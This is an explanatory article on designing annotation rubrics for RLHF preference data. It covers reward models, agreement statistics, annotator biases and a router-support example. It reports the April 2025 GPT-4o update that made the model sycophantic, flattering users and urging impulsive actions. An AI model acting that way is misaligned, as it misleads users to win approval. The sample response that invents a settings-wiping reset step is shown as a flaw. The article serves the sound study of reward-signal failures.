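# Writing rubrics for preference labels: measuring the product objective instead of annotators' personal liking

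## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another, sometimes with a note of how much better. Companies that build AI assistants collect thousands of these labels and train their models to write more of what people chose. Many of the labels come from annotators, who are people paid to judge responses. The standard method for training on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI made prominent in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

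Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, and that qualities like tone or clarity have no answer key.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Second, developers merge the rankings where several annotators judged the same responses. Third, they use the merged rankings to train a reward model, which can score any response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to write responses that score higher.

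### What annotators go by

An annotator told only to "pick the better one" chooses by personal liking, which may not match the product objective. The product objective is what the deployed assistant should achieve for its users, stated so that someone can observe whether it succeeded. For a support assistant, the objective might be that the customer's problem is fixed and they don't come back with it the next day.

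A rubric connects the annotator's choice to the product objective. It consists of written criteria for judging a response, level descriptions, and rules for combining scores. A criterion is one quality the annotator judges, such as factual fidelity. A level description states what a response needs to earn a given score.

Companies rarely publish their rubrics, but NVIDIA did so with a dataset of about 40,000 labelled comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset in detail. Annotators score each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including correctness and clarity. A response gets a 3 on correctness if it mixes right and wrong information but more or less does what the prompt asks. Under one of the rules for combining the criteria, annotators choosing between two responses consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity,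 and mostly ignore length and complexity.

How far annotators should set their own taste aside depends on why the company is asking them. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a matter of fact, or decide on their own authority, as representatives of the public. A rubric written for a product mostly asks for the designers' judgement, like Coyne's sample question, "Which best fits company policy?" Checking a claim against a manual is closer to giving evidence. Asking annotators simply which response they prefer lets them decide on their own authority, which on Coyne's account makes sense only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. OpenAI chose its team of about 40 contractors by a screening test, so they were not such a sample.

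### An example: the orange light

Suppose a company sells home routers and runs a support assistant for them. A customer writes: "The light on my router has gone orange and I've got no internet. What do I do?" The assistant has this excerpt from the manual to work from:

> A steady orange light means the router has power but no internet connection. (1) Check that the cable from the wall socket sits firmly in the WAN port. (2) Unplug the power, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in. (3) If the light is still orange after five minutes, contact your internet provider.

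Response A is warm, long and confident:

> I'm so sorry, losing your connection is really frustrating! The good news is that an orange light is very easy to fix, and we'll have you back online in no time. First, make sure the cable from the wall is pushed firmly into the WAN port. Next, unplug the router, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in. Then press and hold the small reset button on the back for 15 seconds, until the light blinks. This refreshes the link with your provider and clears the problem for good. Your internet will be up again within a couple of minutes. I'm always here if you need anything else!

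Response B is short and plain:

> A steady orange light means the router has power but no internet connection. Check that the cable from the wall socket is firmly in the WAN port. Then unplug the power, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in. If the light is still orange after five minutes, contact your internet provider.

Response A invents a reset step that isn't in the manual. On this imaginary router, a long press on the reset button restores the factory settings and erases the household's Wi-Fi name and password. Response A also omits the manual's advice to call the provider, which is the step that matters if the fault lies outside the house. Response B follows the manual throughout, but annotators who go by their own taste often still favor answers like A.

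### From two responses to one label

The prompts usually come from real use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers' inputs to OpenAI's test interface, and annotators wrote the rest. Two or more models, or two versions of one model, then answer each prompt. Wang and colleagues took each pair of responses from two different models in a pool of 17. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging each pair separately because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

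The material annotators see matters as much as the question they are asked. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a paper on AI answers to search queries, describes a platform that shows annotators the query, the candidate responses and a set of retrieved reference notes, so that they don't have to rely on intuition. Annotators first score each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side. In the router case, the manual excerpt serves the same purpose as the reference notes. The reset step sounds plausible, and an annotator without the excerpt would have to look it up or take it on trust.

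The simplest preference label is a single bit. *Users as Annotators* (2025) writes it as z, which is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The same paper contrasts hired annotators, whose work a company can monitor, with ordinary users who compare responses in passing. Most annotation projects also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Some scales have a middle option for "about the same", but Anthropic's early eight-point scale had none, which forced a choice. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) with no zero, plus an option for "neither response is valid", and asked annotators to justify their answer in a sentence or two.

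Three to five people scored each of NVIDIA's pairs, and the team merged their scores into one. It dropped any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it took the three scores closest together. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair; otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result. For example, scores of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3 are reduced to +2, +2 and +1, which average 1.67 and round to +2. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33 and round to zero, a tie, and the team left ties out of reward-model training.

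In the first example, two of the five annotators preferred the other response, but this rule leaves their preference out of the final label. Coyne notes that a project can instead pass on the share of annotators who chose each response. This suits questions about what a community thinks. When the question is whether an answer follows the manual, annotators who disagree with the majority are more likely to be mistaken, so a single label is easier to defend.

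Merging annotators' labels also assumes that they have underlying preferences to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked for a judgement often produce one on the spot without holding a stable view, especially on contested questions of value. In their tests on existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are more likely to reflect stable views.

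### The reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, which gives out one number, the score, instead of the next word. To learn scores from choices, developers need a rule that connects the two. Almost all of them use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea, that each response has a positive strength and A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the response's score gives the formula above.

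When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that either is preferred is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Among other things, it assumes that a single number per response can account for every choice.

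Training consists of adjusting the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response is two points below. Each adjustment therefore raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the model had the order wrong. Disagreement among annotators leads to a smaller gap between the scores. If 70 of 100 labels favour A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 points above B, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 70% that A is preferred.

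The loss doesn't include annotators' reasons for their choices. The model learns whatever made them choose, as far as it can detect that from the text. If most annotators choose Response A for its warmth, and judge thousands of other pairs the same way, then warm, long, confident answers get high scores, and an invented step lowers those scores only slightly. If annotators instead check the manual and choose B, the same training favors answers that are faithful to the source. According to Lambert, the single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and even the interface they used.

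To see how much a reward model learns the preferences of particular individuals, Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. So most of what a reward model learns is common to the annotators. This is only partly reassuring, because annotators can share a bias towards long answers as well as a concern for accuracy.

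### Training the assistant on the scores

In the last step, the assistant writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The further the assistant drifts from the model it started as, the larger the penalty developers subtract from the score. A reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, so without the penalty the assistant could learn to produce odd responses that get high scores they don't deserve. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it offers no protection from bad labels.

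### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same response gets the same judgement, whether from different annotators or from one annotator on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency across days. Ten people returned after three days to judge pairs they had already seen, under instructions that asked only for their overall preference, and they favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. With 75 comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but many judgements still changed. Choices first marked "slightly better" were the least consistent, and the researchers used only the "much better" ones when they later tested models.

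Between annotators, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement. Raw percentages like this overstate reliability, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Also assuming 50% chance agreement, kappa for the InstructGPT figure is about 0.45.

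Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator gives each answer, so it is not always 50%. Suppose two annotators each pick the longer response nine times in ten. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa slightly below zero.

Kappa has a weighted version for scales with several steps. Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of one. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* of ordered ratings recommends it for reliability studies, and Wang and colleagues used it because a disagreement between −3 and +3 is far more serious than one between −1 and +1. Their kappa was 0.89, which is very high. But they had already removed the outlying scores and the most contested pairs, so this figure measures agreement in the cleaned labels,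 not how well annotators originally agreed.

Validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure, and even perfect agreement cannot establish it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That annotator will be highly consistent, but will be measuring the wrong thing if the designers meant "actionable". In the router example, every annotator might choose A, and choose it again three days later. The label would be perfectly reliable, but training on it would teach the assistant to tell customers to wipe their settings.

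The instructions themselves can also cause a mismatch. When OpenAI collected training labels for InstructGPT, it told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, because deciding when the model should refuse raised design questions that the team left for later. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

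## What labels record when annotators follow their own taste

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how annotators judge text without a rubric. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, and language models wrote most of them. One group of annotators scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Their instructions included the question "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?", which is a direct request for personal liking.

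A separate group answered yes or no for each of ten types of error. Four concern the substance: factual errors, misstatements of the user's request, self-contradiction and irrelevance. Three concern the writing: bad grammar or spelling, repetition, and ignoring a requested format or length. The other three are harmful content, refusing a reasonable request, and exceeding a chatbot's scope, for instance by offering to make a phone call.

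Nobody worked in both groups, so looking for errors couldn't influence the first group's scores. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, so the experiment can't show how annotators would treat problems such as harmful content.

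The effort of checking probably explains much of this. Annotators can spot a refusal at a glance, but they have to look up a fact to check it. The annotators who marked errors agreed far more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) than about facts (0.64).

Asking about each error separately didn't produce fully independent judgements either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated this irrelevant response below the one it was paired with more than 97% of the time. They also marked it down for being false and for contradicting itself, although it was no more likely than any other response to do either, and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria.

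### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how the responses sounded. A hidden instruction told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Since the tone might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses in which each side found a factual error:

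| Instruction to the model | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With the confident instruction, the models made more factual errors and annotators noticed fewer of them. The researchers reported errors about eleven times as often as the annotators. They weren't neutral judges, because they had designed the study and knew what they were looking for, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to their expectations. In the router example, "clears the problem for good" is the sort of phrase that makes an invented step easy to believe.

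A third group rated how assertive each response sounded. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For complexity of language, the correlation was 0.53. These correlations don't show whether confident wording raises the scores or good answers simply sound more confident. The figures in the table are better evidence, because there the researchers changed the tone deliberately.

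The models in those experiments are long obsolete. More recent studies have examined the same question using citations, which a voter can check or take on trust. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a site where users compare AI answers that draw on web searches. It reports that citations supporting the accompanying claim raised an answer's chances of being preferred (a coefficient of 0.29), and that irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference.

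Other voters have been more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about the scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists. Voters can spot such a mismatch without leaving the page, but they have to open a source to learn whether it supports a claim. Annotators probably neglect accuracy most where checking is slow and nobody has asked them to do it.

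### Length, formatting, flattery and vagueness

Confident wording is one example of a surface trait, a feature that can sway judgement without serving the product objective. Researchers have most often measured two others, length and formatting. The French government runs a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes, controlling for which models wrote the answers. When they also controlled for length and language, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. They report a figure of 8.3% for length.

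These effects are small. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. But long answers usually have more bold text and more lists, so the effects can add up. The link with bold text was much stronger in votes after a single exchange (15.8%) than in votes after a longer conversation (3.1%). Users decide whether to keep talking, so this doesn't prove that a longer look makes people favor bold text less. Still, annotation tasks often resemble the single exchange, because annotators quickly compare two answers and move on to the next pair.

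Formatting can also affect judgements of content. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), crowdworkers graded bullet-point answers above essays and news-style texts, and also gave them better marks for logical coherence and coverage. The bullet-point answers may have covered more, or the layout may have made them look thorough, but the grades alone aren't enough to tell which.

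The same lean shows up in data developers train on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, which merges several preference datasets. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

Preferences about length vary a lot between datasets. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses are barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940. Length had a coefficient of 0.141 in SciArena's votes, compared with 0.25 in the general-purpose Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. Preferences about politeness also vary. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three sources of human feedback and reports that annotators in two of them favoured polite responses, while voters in general arena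 data didn't appear to. A team therefore can't assume that its annotators have the biases reported elsewhere, or that they have none.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested each trait in isolation and found weaker evidence that annotators favor them. They had a language model rewrite responses to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each pair. On average, they slightly disfavored the altered versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the trait and their choice, though they picked the flattering version about half the time. For reward models trained on the Skywork data, the correlation was +0.36, and their choices on vagueness differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

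There is little sign that people like vague answers when they compare them carefully with specific ones. For most of the traits, the study's instructions required a detailed justification of every choice and warned that careless work would be rejected, which may have made these judges more attentive than annotators usually are. The researchers suggest that the results also differ from the training data because a trait is easier to notice when it is the only thing that changes. An imbalance in labels therefore doesn't prove that annotators preferred padding after careful comparison, and a reward model can pick up and exaggerate even a modest imbalance.

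### No opinion, a new opinion, or another reading of the question

Surface traits can sway a judgement most when the annotator has little else to base it on. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways a label can fail to record a stable, shared preference.

An annotator may have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to a policy question had almost no relation to their answers when they were asked again later. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI responses. In one exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered a greeting and asked how it could help. The same annotator scored this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

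In other cases annotators build an opinion on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Such a reply can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator is thinking about at the time. Wording also affects ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

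Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the annotator having no opinion and 14 to the annotator improvising one. Because they chose the cases for their inconsistency and classified them by their own reading, the counts don't show how common either problem is across the dataset. The cases do show which material is risky. They attributed all the inconsistent scores for generic content to missing opinions, and most of those for questions of value to improvised ones.

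Finally, annotators can have firm preferences but understand the question differently. The annotator mentioned earlier reads "helpful" as "informative". Another who reads it as "emotionally supportive" has a good reason to choose Response A in the router example, because it contains sympathy about the lost connection.

*Personality Matters* (2025) reports how participants, grouped by a personality questionnaire, rated two models they had worked with. On average, "Idealists" gave Claude 3.5 a rating of 4.4 out of 5 and GPT-4 a 3.6, while "Rationals" gave Claude a 3.7 and GPT-4 a 4.3. In their comments, Rationals judged the models on precision and on completing the task, while Idealists cared more about being understood. If the two groups were the same size, the pooled averages would be 4.05 for Claude and 3.95 for GPT-4, almost a tie, although neither group thought the models were nearly equal.

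Repeating a question can reveal that an annotator has no opinion or is improvising one, but not that annotators interpret the question differently, since each may answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest discarding or down-weighting labels with no opinion behind them, and asking more carefully when people improvise. When annotators interpret the question differently, the question needs to be fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a definition may not be enough, since a phrase like "assists the user" is as open to interpretation as "helpful" was.

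### What people like and what helps them

Even a firm preference that everyone shares can be a poor guide to what works. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants picked the plan they expected to help them more, then tried to answer the question using one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers measured a plan's helpfulness by whether people answered correctly on the first try and how long they took, adjusting for each person's skill.

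The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Noise may explain some of the mismatch between preference and helpfulness, because the study recorded 4,388 attempts with 600 plans, and about seven attempts per plan isn't many for deciding which of two decent plans works better. A second test didn't depend on ranking individual plans. The study assigned plans at random, so the researchers could compare people who received the plan they had wanted with people who received the other one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate.

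One trivia question asked for the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. One plan for answering it told people to look for his "major films", and the other told them to look for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second plan, perhaps because it sounds more engaging, but it sent several of them to an irrelevant page. Only 67% of those who used it answered correctly, while everyone who used the first plan did. Annotators almost never follow the instructions they compare, such as pressing the reset button in the router example, so they usually miss flaws that appear only when someone does.

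In this study people liked plans with fewer and shorter steps, whereas people usually prefer long answers. This makes sense for people who are about to do the work themselves. Shorter plans were no more helpful for the maths questions, but they were more helpful for trivia, where the taste for brevity happened to match the objective.

Evidence from programming is similar but weaker. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers worked with different AI assistants. They spent less time coding with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, yet accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's and 15% of GPT-3.5's. The difference between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. The difference between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 is less likely to be, and the researchers suggest possible causes, such as a slight delay or suggestions that seemed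 to lack context.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a preference for agreeable answers contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. On 25 April, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for about 500 million people a week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

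OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

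The checks before release had a similar weakness. Standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not made sure that either the new training signal or the trial measured it.

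This wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The clicks came from users reacting to their own conversations, whereas hired annotators usually compare two responses to someone else's question. Both kinds of feedback can reward an answer that pleases at the time, before anyone knows whether it was good.

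### Why more annotators don't cure a shared bias

Buying more labels can make up for unreliable ones if annotators make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct for a taste that the annotators share.

Suppose that Response B is better than Response A by 1.0 on the product objective, in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula, but loses 1.2 on style because annotators like A's warmth and length. Then

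P(B chosen) = σ(1.0 − 1.2) = σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45

A single annotator picks the better response 45% of the time. Now let 101 annotators with the same taste vote independently, and take the majority's choice as the label. B needs at least 51 votes, and it gets them only about 16% of the time. The table also shows what happens if A's advantage on style shrinks by half, to 0.6:

| Number of annotators | Majority picks B, style costs B 1.2 | Majority picks B, style costs B 0.6 |
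|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% |
| 11 | 37% | 75% |
| 101 | 16% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Extra votes make the majority verdict more likely to match whatever annotators already lean towards. Training on every individual label instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the reward model learns to score B 0.2 points below A, and more labels only make its estimate of that wrong figure more precise.

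The calculation overstates the problem because real annotators don't all have identical tastes. But their tastes do overlap a lot, as the InstructGPT test on held-out annotators suggested.

Correcting for a single trait during training is risky too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers. Their model wrote shorter answers, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

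The right-hand column of the table suggests that it would be better to change what annotators pay attention to before they choose. Hosking and colleagues have some evidence that this is possible. Their error-marking group also gave each response an overall score, and those scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. The researchers treat this as priming, which distorts the results if the aim is to learn what people would think unprompted, but it is useful to a company that wants its labels to reflect particular qualities.

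### When liking belongs in the objective

Liking still has some value as evidence. OpenAI lists whether users like a response among the things it considers in training, along with correctness and safety, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone who dislikes an answer may have noticed a real fault without being able to name it.

Some apparent biases may also reflect quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found that each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6.3% among long ones. This is roughly what one would expect if voters wanted enough information but didn't value length beyond that. They also found that correcting the site's model ranking for style didn't bring it closer to independent tests of ability. The correlation with one broad index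 of capability was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after correcting for length and language as well. The difference from correcting for formatting is within the margin of error, so the comparison doesn't show that the raw ranking is better, but it does give a reason not to treat every preference for structure as a mistake.

Users' taste can also affect whether an answer works in practice. Balepur and colleagues studied 100 failed attempts to follow unhelpful plans and found that most failed because people or models carried out correct steps badly. A customer who finds an accurate answer cold or hard to read may give up halfway through. They also warn that training only on what helps could become paternalistic, like telling people to eat their vegetables, and they see no reason why a helpful answer shouldn't also suit the user's taste. For the router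 assistant, that would mean adding Response A's sympathy to Response B's instructions and leaving out the reset step.

How much weight liking deserves depends on the product. A support assistant succeeds if the user's connection comes back, and pleasantness is secondary. The main purpose of an app that writes bedtime stories is enjoyment, so a rubric for it shouldn't tell annotators to ignore enjoyment. But the users' enjoyment is what matters, and an adult annotator's enjoyment of a story is weak evidence of whether a five-year-old will ask for another.

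## From a product objective to a list of criteria

Before writing any criteria, a team has to decide whose judgement it wants. The three roles Coyne describes differ most clearly when an annotator and the company's designers disagree about a response. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them. If annotators supply evidence, designers who ignore them discard that information. If annotators hold authority as representatives of the public, the company has agreed to act on their decision, within limits, even when it thinks they are wrong.

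Coyne splits the evidence role in two, because a question of fact needs different people from a question about what a community thinks. Someone with medical training can judge whether a dose of medicine is correct. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on how people take it, so the company needs a representative sample, or people who are good at telling what others think. Each role has consequences for how the company picks annotators, words the question and checks the answers:

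| Role | Whom to choose | A question that suits it | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or annotators with each other |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | From what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with each other |
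| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither comparison |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the assistant be able to write this? | Use neither comparison |

Agreement among annotators is a sign of good work only when the question has one correct answer. If a town is split over whether a lyric is offensive, an accurate survey will show the split. A survey company that removes the dissenters will get a high kappa, but its result will be wrong.

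Companies often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That makes the annotators' role extension, but the annotators were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could take to mean applying company policy, following their own conscience or guessing at public opinion. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree, but doesn't test the idea.

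Coyne points out that even when the designers' judgement counts most, they may be trying to measure something other than their own preferences. A router company, for example, wants to get its customers back online, whatever its designers like to read. It should therefore choose annotators who can tell whether an answer would get a customer online, even if they think very differently from the designers.

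### Guidelines for one view or for many

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ask people who build datasets for natural language processing (NLP) to make a similar choice. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators apply their own beliefs, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one belief that the dataset's creators have written down. A researcher studying how groups differ over hate speech needs descriptive guidelines, while a social network enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues criticize creators who never choose, because their labels neither survey annotators' beliefs nor consistently apply one policy.

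The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the question about criteria with only a short definition.

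| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

An agreement of 73.9% may sound respectable, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

The most useful result for anyone writing a rubric comes from the control group, which was given an impersonal question and a definition. These made no measurable difference. The annotators disagreed about much the same posts as the people who went by personal feeling, probably because they kept applying their own views. A company whose rubric says only "judge by how helpful the response is to the customer" should expect something similar. This is one small experiment, on single posts instead of pairs of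 responses, and the high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

The choice also changes how a team should handle disagreement between annotators. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the team can fix either problem. In a descriptive project, annotators may disagree because they hold different beliefs or because someone made a careless mistake, and the team can't tell which from the labels alone.

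Cost is also a practical reason for product rubrics to be prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a study that had 641 people label just 15 examples. NVIDIA's three to five annotators per pair are too few for that, and a team that needs labels for thousands of pairs can rarely afford a survey on each one.

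Even long guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with personal judgement. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. A team can keep its list of criteria short by deriving them from what the product has to achieve.

### Six steps, applied to the router assistant

The first step is to name the user, the task and an observable outcome. The router company's user is a customer at home who has lost the internet, has probably never opened a router's settings and may be reading on a phone. The task is to get back online or find out who can fix the fault. The outcome is that the customer either gets back online or calls the provider, and doesn't come back the next day with the same problem.

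Some outcomes that are easy to measure would mislead the team. Customers may stop writing because they gave up, not because their problem was solved. They also often give a thumbs-up, the kind of feedback that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, before they have tried the suggested fix.

Second, the team collects real conversations that didn't lead to the intended outcome. If the assistant hasn't launched, the team can use old emails and call notes from human support staff instead. Teams that list good qualities from memory tend to write "helpful, clear and accurate", which would fit any product and which annotators will interpret differently.

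Suppose the company reads 50 conversations after which the customer returned with the same fault. For each one, the team writes down the main thing that went wrong, in plain words, before it names any criterion:

| What went wrong | Conversations |
|---|---|
| A step was too vague to follow, such as "check your network settings" | 12 |
| The response contained a step that isn't in the manual | 11 |
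| The customer had no idea what to do when the steps failed | 9 |
| The response left out one of the manual's steps | 8 |
| The response promised a result that didn't come | 6 |
| The response was curt or blamed the customer, who stopped reading | 4 |

Reading only failures can mislead the team, so it should also read some successful conversations. If 30 of the 50 failures began with a long greeting, and so did 30 of 50 successes, the greetings probably didn't cause the failures. This sample also misses customers who gave up without saying so, so the team should check returned routers and cancelled contracts too. The counts don't measure importance, since one invented step that wipes a household's settings may do more damage than a dozen vague ones.

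Third, the team groups the failures by their effect on the customer. In 17 of these conversations, the response gave the customer something unsupported to rely on. In 29, it left the customer without a usable next step, and in 4, its tone put the customer off. These groups become the criteria of factual fidelity, actionability and tone.

The fourth step is to write each criterion as a question about the response, such as "Could someone who has never opened a router's settings carry out every step?" Two annotators who disagree on the answer can point to the step they disagree about. "Are you happy with this answer?" is a question about the annotator. "Do you find this clear?" is partly about the annotator too, because someone who has set up a dozen routers finds nearly everything clear. Results from the control group in the hate speech experiment suggest that good wording won't be enough without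 level descriptions and examples.

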